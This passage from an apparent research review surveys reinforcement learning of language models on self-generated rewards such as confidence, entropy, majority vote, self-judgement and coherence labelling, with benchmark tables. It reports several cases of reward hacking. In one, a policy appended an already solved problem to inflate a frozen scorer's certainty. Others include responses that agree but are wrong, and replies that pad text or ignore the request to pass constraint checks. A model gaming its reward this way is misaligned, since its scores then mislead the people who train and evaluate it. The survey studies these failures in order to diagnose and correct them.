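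In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and another 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming prompts. On most tasks, the results were competitive with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and they were better on LeetCode programming problems and two mathematics benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B gained less. On a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality, a Qwen2.5 model didn't improve at all. Agarwal and colleagues stopped each run according to its results on a validation set. If that set had known answers, the method still needed some labels.

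Li and colleagues used the model's raw probability as the reward and trained for only 10 or 20 updates on the questions of AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024 itself. The only baseline was the model before this training, which they say "often fails to function properly" when tested directly. A reward that only taught the model to answer in the expected way could therefore have produced a large gain.

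Rewards based on agreement among samples worked too. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* presents a softer version of majority voting, which groups a model's responses by meaning and rewards each response according to the size of its group. This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics benchmarks and Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

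He and colleagues, one of whom was first author on *TTRL*, tested whether majority-vote training does more than reproduce the vote. They trained two models on a small set of competition questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions.

| Model | Vote among 1,024 samples, before training | Single response, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

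If training had only moved each question's probability to its original majority answer, a single response could not have become more accurate than the vote. The majority must therefore have changed on some questions, probably because learning from one question affected the answers to others. (The paper names the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the untrained models' accuracies, about 28% and 33%, are closer to the scores Li and colleagues report for the same models on AMC, an easier competition.)

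### Does a live scorer resist hacking?

Zhao and colleagues also trained a policy using self-certainty scores from a frozen copy of the base model as the reward. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This presumably raised the average self-certainty because the added tokens were easy to predict. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the scores came from the current policy instead, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a reward that changes along with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation.

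The comparison is useful, but it doesn't establish a general rule, because predictable padding can raise a live average as well as a frozen one. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar failure with a live scorer. When they first applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B, the model solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one, and it did this more often as training went on. They stabilised training by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling 16 responses per problem.

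In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues ran a close replication, also with live self-certainty. They used the same 3-billion-parameter base model, MATH problems, KL weight and number of problems per update. They also trained the instruction-tuned version of the model.

| Model and benchmark | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, MATH500 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
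| Base, GSM8K | 64.9 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 70.1 | 67.0 |
| Instruct, MATH500 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 86.0 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 74.5 |

The base model's MATH500 score rose for 20 updates and then fell below its starting point, but Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy stayed near its peak through two passes over the same data, or about 117 updates. The learning rate may explain the difference, since they found their method sensitive to it. With Qwen2.5-7B, a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ led to a brief rise and then a decline, while 1 × 10⁻⁶ did not lead to a decline.

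### Base and instruction-tuned models

The instruction-tuned model in the table got worse from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its low initial entropy, which left little uncertainty for training to remove. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved, while a mixture with 20% improved little or not at all.

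A model's starting entropy may indicate how much it can gain at first without indicating how long the gain will last. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version of the same size that had already been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The base model started with higher entropy, but by 200 updates its majority-vote reward almost never matched the reward computed from true answers. For the other model, agreement between the two rewards stayed above 80%.

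*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* seems to contradict the result for instruction-tuned models. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded low token entropy in six such models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and average accuracy rose for all six. But for every benchmark except GSM8K, they trained on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, which had separate training questions, five of the six models gained 1.1 points or less. Four of those five started above 85%, so they had less room to improve. The sixth, a Mistral model, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%.

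### Five rewards, trained until they failed

He et al. ran the most thorough comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, majority voting matched or exceeded training on correct answers on all three benchmarks. The reward then kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell.

To check whether poor settings caused the collapse, they varied the sampling temperature, the number of responses per problem, the KL penalty and the mini-batch size (problems per update). Majority-vote runs with 32 responses per problem collapsed within 180 updates, and those with 16 collapsed within 220. Runs with eight or fewer lasted through a full pass over the data. More responses make each vote more reliable, but they also seem to make the policy settle on its current majority answer sooner.

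The most damaging change was splitting a batch of 64 problems into updates on one problem at a time, which caused collapse within 20 updates. Most of those updates used rewards computed before the policy had changed. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes over the data.

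They then compared five rewards, tuning the settings for each separately:

- **Self-certainty and majority vote** declined slowly and didn't collapse within one pass.
- **Raw probability** led to very short responses.
- **Length-averaged log-likelihood and negative token entropy** led to repetitive text.

Self-certainty was the least sensitive to the settings, but it also improved accuracy less.

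Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures in other models. With summed log-likelihood as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became shorter and less accurate. With length-averaged log-likelihood, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses grew longer until training became unstable. Negative entropy made Qwen2.5-1.5B repeat a single character whatever the prompt. On Qwen2.5-3B, it reached about the same peak as self-certainty and then declined steadily.

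Larger models didn't take longer to collapse. With majority voting as the reward, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed about 40 updates before the 3-billion-parameter one. The 14-billion-parameter models that Zhao and colleagues trained, the largest in any of these studies, did improve, but those runs used a different reward and a low learning rate.

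### Why the collapse is worse than sharpening predicts

In He and colleagues' worst runs, accuracy ended far below that of the model's original majority vote. It would have leveled off at the vote's accuracy if the responses to each problem had simply converged on the original majority answer. By the end of these runs, nearly every response was wrong but agreed with the others, even on problems the model had previously solved, and fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those from true answers.

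A policy that gave every problem the same answer would produce this pattern, and Ding's model predicts such a policy when the training set is large enough. He and colleagues also cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), which had already described reward hacking under majority-vote training.

To avoid interference between problems, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 passes, using length-averaged log-likelihood as the reward. In 22 runs, the model's answer under greedy decoding stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. The answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two runs that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually right, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first.

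They then trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. This shows that training on wrong answers to one problem can help with another, but the two test problems were favourable. They were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it already tended to give its correct responses a high reward.

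### Small training sets

Training was more stable with fewer problems. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k with majority voting, for 600 updates each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

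They explain this as local overfitting, in which the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing how it responds in general. After 600 updates, the policy trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the original, and the one trained on 512 had about twice that. The result also fits Ding's model.

Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 didn't collapse either, and it improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024. This helps explain why researchers who trained directly on small test sets, such as Zuo, Prabhudesai, Li and their colleagues, reported gains without a later fall. Li and colleagues also stopped training after at most 20 updates.

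Training on a small set of problems can improve a model even when the rewards are wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After the first 100 updates, none of the majority votes matched the true answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose, so the gain can't have come from rewarding correct answers to the training problems.

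### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that random or wrong rewards also improved some Qwen models. A random reward is unrelated to the response, so its expected update is zero in an ordinary policy gradient. Any systematic improvement must come from another part of the training procedure, such as the limits GRPO places on the size of each policy change.

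Prabhudesai and colleagues tested a random reward on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with a reward given only for putting the answer in the required format. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 50.2% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Correct format only | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% |
| Negative entropy | 57.7% |

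The random reward produced about a third as much gain as negative entropy. Nearly half of the remaining difference comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. Without AIME, majority voting and negative entropy perform about equally.

Across all six models, negative entropy raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points and the format reward raised it by 2.8, so better formatting could account for about half of the gain from negative entropy. The rest is evidence that confidence carries some useful information, at least when a model trains on the questions it will be tested on.

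Random rewards don't help every model. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with a random reward, its performance fell sharply, whereas a self-certainty reward improved it. The improvement in that setup therefore can't be a benefit that any reward would produce, although part of it could still be better formatting.

Zhang and colleagues checked this directly by counting right answers separately from correctly formatted ones. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B initially gave 291 right answers, of which 31 were in the wrong format and so earned no credit. After 20 updates on self-certainty, it gave 289 right answers, all but one in the correct format. Its score rose by about six points, but it solved no more problems than before. After 40 updates, it gave 261 right answers. (The paper's text says 235, but the detailed counts add up to 261, which also matches the reported accuracy.)

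Limits on response length can also make gains look larger. In the same study, negative entropy raised Qwen3-4B from 59.1% to 79.8% on MATH500, with responses capped at 3,072 tokens. Examples from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show how this could happen. The untrained model found the right answer after 2,800 or 2,900 tokens, then kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates, it stopped in time and got credit. After 80, it made an arithmetic error on one of these problems and didn't check its work. Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "but" and "check" became less common during training, which at first reduces needless rechecking but later removes useful checks too.

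Training a model to be less confident can also raise its benchmark scores. A blog post by Wang, *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, discusses an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 27.4 points on MATH500 when trained only to raise its entropy. Li and colleagues rewarded confidence instead and reported almost the same gain, 26.8 points, for the same model and benchmark. It is unlikely that both gains came from better mathematical reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues note that training to raise entropy eventually collapses, so the two objectives produce similar results only at the start.

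Li and colleagues' pseudo-code gives another reason to doubt that confidence caused the gains they report. It weights each response by its probability plus a constant, for which they recommend a value such as 0.1. The probability of a whole solution is usually much smaller than that, so the constant makes up almost all of the weight. High- and low-probability responses then count nearly equally, and the method is essentially ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own samples.

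Another possible explanation is that Qwen models had already seen some of the benchmark problems, so any training might bring out memorised answers. The results on OLMo-2 count against this as a complete explanation, because its training data is public. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* also pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that excluded the test problems. Minimising entropy on one unlabelled example for about ten updates still improved the model's mathematics, logic and programming, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. One example can't teach a model much mathematics, so the update must have mostly changed how the model used what it already knew.

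Training on confidence may still be useful as a first stage. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass on self-certainty and then one pass on correct answers. The model scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes on correct answers. Averaging the two training signals did slightly worse than using correct answers alone.

He and colleagues also propose choosing which models to train further by how long they take to collapse. They ran majority-vote training on seven models, with settings chosen to make them fail quickly, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 updates. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on correct answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. The paper says the test needs no labels, but it defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with those from true answers, which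 can't be measured without labels.

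## Does asking the model to judge its own answers escape the circularity?

A model can also score a finished response by answering a new question about it, such as "Is this answer right?" The probability-of-"True" reward works this way. The same weights produce the response and the judgement, so the judgement can't draw on facts that the model never learned. But the new question can lead to a different computation. When asked for the capital of Australia, the model has to choose between "Sydney" and "Canberra" from the question alone. When asked to judge the answer "Sydney", it reads the name first, and the name may bring in facts that count against it, such as Sydney being the capital of New South Wales. Similarly, someone who can't solve an equation can often check a proposed solution by substituting it.

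The model's verdict is usually a single word, so the length and wording of the response no longer directly affect the score, and all three wordings of "Canberra" can score equally well. But the model may repeat the mistake it made in answering when it judges the answer. A judgement adds independent evidence only if it separates right from wrong among responses that the model was equally likely to write.

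### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as the accuracy a model gains when its own judgements filter or reweight its responses:

$$\mathrm{gap}=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi),\qquad \pi_w(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$$

Here $J$ is average accuracy and $w$ is the weight that the judgement gives a response, such as 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. If a judge accepts 80% of the right responses about Australia and 40% of the wrong ones, the accepted responses are right 71% of the time. The original responses were right 55% of the time, so the gap is 16 points. A judge that accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate has a gap of zero, however strict it is.

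Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 responses per question. On mathematics, the smallest models mostly couldn't improve on their own answers. With suitable judging prompts, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew with pretraining compute. The gap also widened when a stronger model judged the same writer's answers. It narrowed when the same judge assessed a stronger writer, because better models make subtler mistakes.

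The gap also depended on the task. The table gives percentages for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, accuracy | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Trivia, gap | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku, accuracy | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Sudoku, gap | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

A model can check a sudoku answer against the rules without knowing the solution, but only the largest model could do this reliably. Trivia answers can't be checked this way, and a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise the correct answer either.

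Newer work did find a gap between recognising facts and producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and they retained recognition better after training on other material. With enough exposure to the facts, the gap usually closed. A trivia benchmark probably contains many facts that a model knows well or not at all, which may be why Song and colleagues found so little of this gap. Song and colleagues' models also had to reject their own wrong answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the false ones.

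After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on altered facts, the models wrote the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well when judging answers. On those facts, their judgements were less reliable than their answers.

A positive gap doesn't show that a judgement is independent of likelihood. Selecting the likeliest of several samples also raises accuracy, so a judge that ranked answers only by likelihood could have a positive gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* defines the gap with a majority vote as the verifier, and finds a positive gap on three datasets without asking the model to judge anything.

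### Do judges favour familiar text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. For each pair of models, the two models' average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, which can't happen if both apply the same standard. GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell with that ability.

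That correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Swapping the labels that named each summary's author reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one dataset, but had no clear effect on the other. Showing the same two summaries in the opposite order also changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89%.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared language models' judgments with human votes on chatbot conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. However, people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these comparisons, so a judge that chose the usually better writer in close cases would show a similar pattern even if it had no bias towards its own writing.

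They also found that most of the open models they tested favoured text with low perplexity, which means a high average log-likelihood, more strongly than people did. For most of these models, the preference was about equally strong whether or not the judge had written the text. This preference matters more for self-training than a bias towards the model's own work. Every response comes from the same model, so GRPO's normalisation removes any equal bonus for the model's own work. The preference for predictable text remains and pulls the judge's ranking back towards the likelihood ranking.

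Later tests try to separate bias from real differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own response with a trusted reference judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for a similar model's wrong answers, because judges are less reliable on hard questions, whoever wrote the answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten recent judges gave their own text significantly higher raw scores and two gave it significantly lower ones. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences.

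*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found bias that predictability couldn't fully explain. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, self-preference measured 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on medical questions, where 1 means no bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, so using a sibling model as the judge may not help much.

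Models in these studies mostly judged open-ended writing, where quality is partly a matter of taste. Judgements of factual answers can also shift depending on whose turn an answer appears in, as the ownership bias described earlier shows.

### Training on self-judgements

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a model training repeatedly on scores it gave its own responses. Song and colleagues cite it among earlier work in which the gains stopped after a few rounds, and they found the same with Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. It fell that far in one round when the score was just the probability of the word "Correct".

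Training also narrowed the range of answers. After several rounds, a small set of samples was more likely than before to include a right answer, but a large set was less likely to. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge rejected rare right answers, which is the same loss that sharpening causes.

He et al. got more lasting gains on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 37, one solution is 8 × 5 − 3. Finding an expression requires search, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression and then answered a second prompt, which listed the rules to check and asked for a true-or-false verdict.

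Both models reached higher accuracy on new puzzles with this reward than with length-averaged log-likelihood. This is the most direct evidence here that a judgement can add something to a likelihood. Around update 200, the judge's verdicts matched the true results less often, apparently because the policy had found expressions that the judge wrongly accepted. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the true success rate rose throughout.

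The recovery in agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a judge that accepted everything would agree with the truth more often as the policy improved. The steady rise in true success is more convincing, and the task plausibly explains it. If the policy becomes more confident in a wrong expression, the expression still has the same value, so a judge that does the arithmetic will still reject it. With a live likelihood reward, the extra confidence would raise the score.

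He and colleagues classify this reward as external, although the model does the checking and can do it badly. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two judging prompts they tried. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and rose from above 60% to above 80%. A short program could check Countdown answers without mistakes, so the method would be most useful where people can state the rules of a check but can't easily program it.

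### Labels that predict one another

A model can also judge many answers together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a dataset of claims, such as "this solution is correct", and search for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), scores a labelled dataset $D$ by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(\ell_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus i)-I(D)$$

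where $\ell_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$ and $D\setminus i$ is the rest of the labelled data. The sum measures how well a frozen pretrained model predicts each label after reading all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled true. Without this term, the search can settle on giving every claim the same label, which is easy to predict. On one dataset, that almost always happened.

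The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck on early mistakes, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The final labels then serve as training data.

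The table shows the test accuracy of Llama models that learned from different labels. The reference labels are the benchmarks' correct answers, except on Alpaca, where one person chose each training label and four people voted on each test label.

| Task | Reference or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
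| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM nearly matched correct labels and did better than the single human labels on Alpaca. On the blog task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant performed as well as one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A reward model from the same company graded both assistants, so the result depends partly on how that model scores answers.

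*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) found that much of this gain needs no elaborate search. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones, presumably by making the task clear. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, correct labels added about 10 points, while the model's own labels mostly added less or nothing and sometimes led to collapse.

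They also found that the contradiction rule for TruthfulQA uses the true labels to decide which answers must agree, so the TruthfulQA result isn't fully unsupervised. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

ICM is still a likelihood method. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates it to maximising the joint likelihood of a model's behaviour across many questions. ICM uses the likelihood of the labels rather than of the answers' wording, so it doesn't penalise long or unusual answers. But its search finds whichever concept the model most readily uses to sort the examples, which may not be the intended one. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer that preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.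 Anthropic, where much of the work took place, adds that ICM doesn't suit long inputs, because the prompt has to hold many labelled examples.

A misleading concept can harm a model's judgment of its own answers more than a missing one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including one similar to ICM that uses less compute. In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on questions of political value as on mathematics.

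ICM can also work for one group and fail for another. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to infer how people in different countries would answer survey questions. On average, ICM matched real labels, but it didn't significantly help for Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse.

### Which judgements add independent evidence

Self-judgment is most independent when the model can check its answer against rules that any right answer must satisfy. Countdown, sudoku and the Hamiltonian cycles discussed earlier all have such rules. Logical constraints also add evidence, because two different answers to a sum can't both be right, whatever the model's probabilities are, though the constraint doesn't identify the right one. Asking a model to confirm a fact it has just stated adds much less, except perhaps for facts it has only partly learned. General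 ratings of quality are the least independent, because models tend to rate familiar text highly.

Asking the model to judge its answers in several ways can help a little. For Qwen-2-72B, Song and colleagues' three judging methods each had a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the responses that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7. But if the model has consistently learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney." will pass all three.

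## What makes a likelihood reward more reliable?

Correcting a mistake that a model has consistently learned takes information from outside the model. Researchers have tried remedies ranging from adding no such information to checking every answer. Some improve how the reward ranks responses, some limit how far a policy can optimize it, and some only delay the failure of training.

### Stopping before the collapse

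The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls, without changing the reward. He et al. define a model's Model Collapse Step as the number of updates it can undergo in majority-vote training before it collapses. They use this number to choose models for further training and treat it as a measure of the model prior, their term for how well a model's initial confidence agrees with correctness.

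He et al. conclude that the model prior, not the training settings, determines when collapse occurs. But the settings greatly changed the timing in their own runs, so collapse timing can only be used to compare models trained with identical settings. Measuring it also requires some known correct answers.

Without true answers to compare against, the reward doesn't show when accuracy falls. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 updates with self-certainty, negative token entropy or length-averaged log-likelihood as the reward. Average reward had almost no correlation with true accuracy over the course of each run, and self-certainty stayed high after accuracy had collapsed.

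Response length was a better warning sign. In all three runs, responses started getting longer at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Other rewards, such as raw probability, shorten responses, so monitoring would have to catch changes in both directions. Stopping training in time preserves the early gains but doesn't improve the ranking.

### A floor and a ceiling

Another option is to cap the reward so that a policy gains nothing by raising its likelihood past a certain point. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, for prompts that combine a request with constraints on the reply. A program can check whether the reply meets the constraints, but not whether it answers the request. For example, when asked for a reply with exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Language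 models judging quality gave this 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply to the same request without the constraint.

For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and reply $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x)$$

The program covers the first term, and the last term is the same for every reply. Yoon and colleagues first tried to supply the middle term directly by adding a bonus of $\alpha\exp(\ell)$, with $\alpha = 0.1$, only to replies that satisfied at least one constraint. Here $\ell$ is the reply's average log-likelihood per token, given the request alone, under a frozen copy of the starting model.

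The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B. The last three rows use the corrected method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), with and without each of its two bounds.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality, out of 10 | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
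| Checks and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Training on the checks alone produced short replies that ignored the request. Training with the likelihood bonus produced long, repetitive replies, a failure that Yoon and colleagues call likelihood inflation. The share of unique two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%.

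The bonus had this effect even though raising $\ell$ from −1.50 to −0.68 adds only 0.03 to a reward that can reach 1. This is probably because GRPO ignores the scale of rewards. When every reply to a prompt satisfies the same number of constraints, the bonus alone determines which replies training reinforces.

To set CALIF's bounds, the frozen model writes one reply to the request with the constraints and one without them. The average log-likelihoods of these replies, both computed given the request alone, are the floor $\ell_0$ and the ceiling $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new reply satisfies, its reward is

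$$r=\begin{cases}v & \text{if }\ell<\ell_0\\ v+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[v>0] & \text{if }\ell_0\leq\ell\leq\ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if }\ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

The bonus is constant between the bounds, so making a reply there more likely gains nothing. A reply above the ceiling loses even its credit for meeting the constraints. The ceiling is noisy when it is set by a single sampled reply, since a policy that wrote exactly like the unconstrained model would exceed it about half the time. But estimating the bounds from eight replies of each kind gave similar results.

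Yoon and colleagues tested CALIF on two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning before the reply, and on Tülu 3 8B. On average over these five configurations, training on the checks alone raised the share of constraints satisfied from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised the share to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59. Its gain in constraints satisfied was less than half as large, but some of the gain from the checks alone came from replies that had become much worse. On prompts where the starting model had failed the checks and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checks alone and by 0.28 with CALIF.

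A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. When the penalty was strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's original quality, the model satisfied 23.0% of constraints, barely above its starting point. CALIF requires two extra replies per prompt before training and at most one extra pass per reply through a model already used for the KL penalty.

CALIF limits the optimisation but does little to improve the ranking of answers. "Sydney." and "Canberra." could both fall between the bounds and earn the same bonus. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the starting model already answering requests well.

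### A ratio to a baseline

Curated text can add information about what good responses look like. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a general model $\pi_b$, fine-tunes it on high-quality writing to get a specialist $\pi_s$, and freezes both. It then compares two rewards for training the specialist further. One, the plain confidence reward, is the frozen specialist's average log-probability per token.

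This reward pushes the policy towards the specialist's most likely tokens. In prose, such tokens tend to form stock phrases, so the policy's writing becomes predictable and repetitive. Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias. Their correction, TCER, rewards each token by

$$r_t=\log\pi_s(y_t)+k\,\big(1-\pi_s(y_t)\big)^{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_s(y_t)}{\pi_b(y_t)}$$

with $k=3$ and $\lambda=2$, and averages over the response. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The log-ratio is positive for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and the factor in front of it shrinks towards zero for tokens the specialist already expects.

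Suppose the specialist and the general model both give a token a probability of 0.9. Its reward is −0.11 with or without TCER's correction. A token with a probability of 0.2 under the specialist and 0.02 under the general model gets −1.61 from plain confidence and 2.81 from TCER. TCER can therefore give a less predictable token a higher reward than a predictable one if the less predictable token is typical of the curated writing.

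The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three writing tests and the average over all nine tests Wang and colleagues used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o graded the writing.

| Training | Long texts | Open questions | Literature and arts | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 83.1 | 73.7 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| Then plain confidence | 84.5 | 79.0 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| Then TCER | 86.3 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 75.9 |
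| TCER without the factor $(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}$ | 81.5 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 72.3 |
| TCER without $\log\pi_s$ | 76.2 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 68.3 |

TCER improved on fine-tuning by almost twice as much as plain confidence did. It also helped in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over six benchmarks rose from 44.1% after fine-tuning to 48.9% with plain confidence and 50.2% with TCER.

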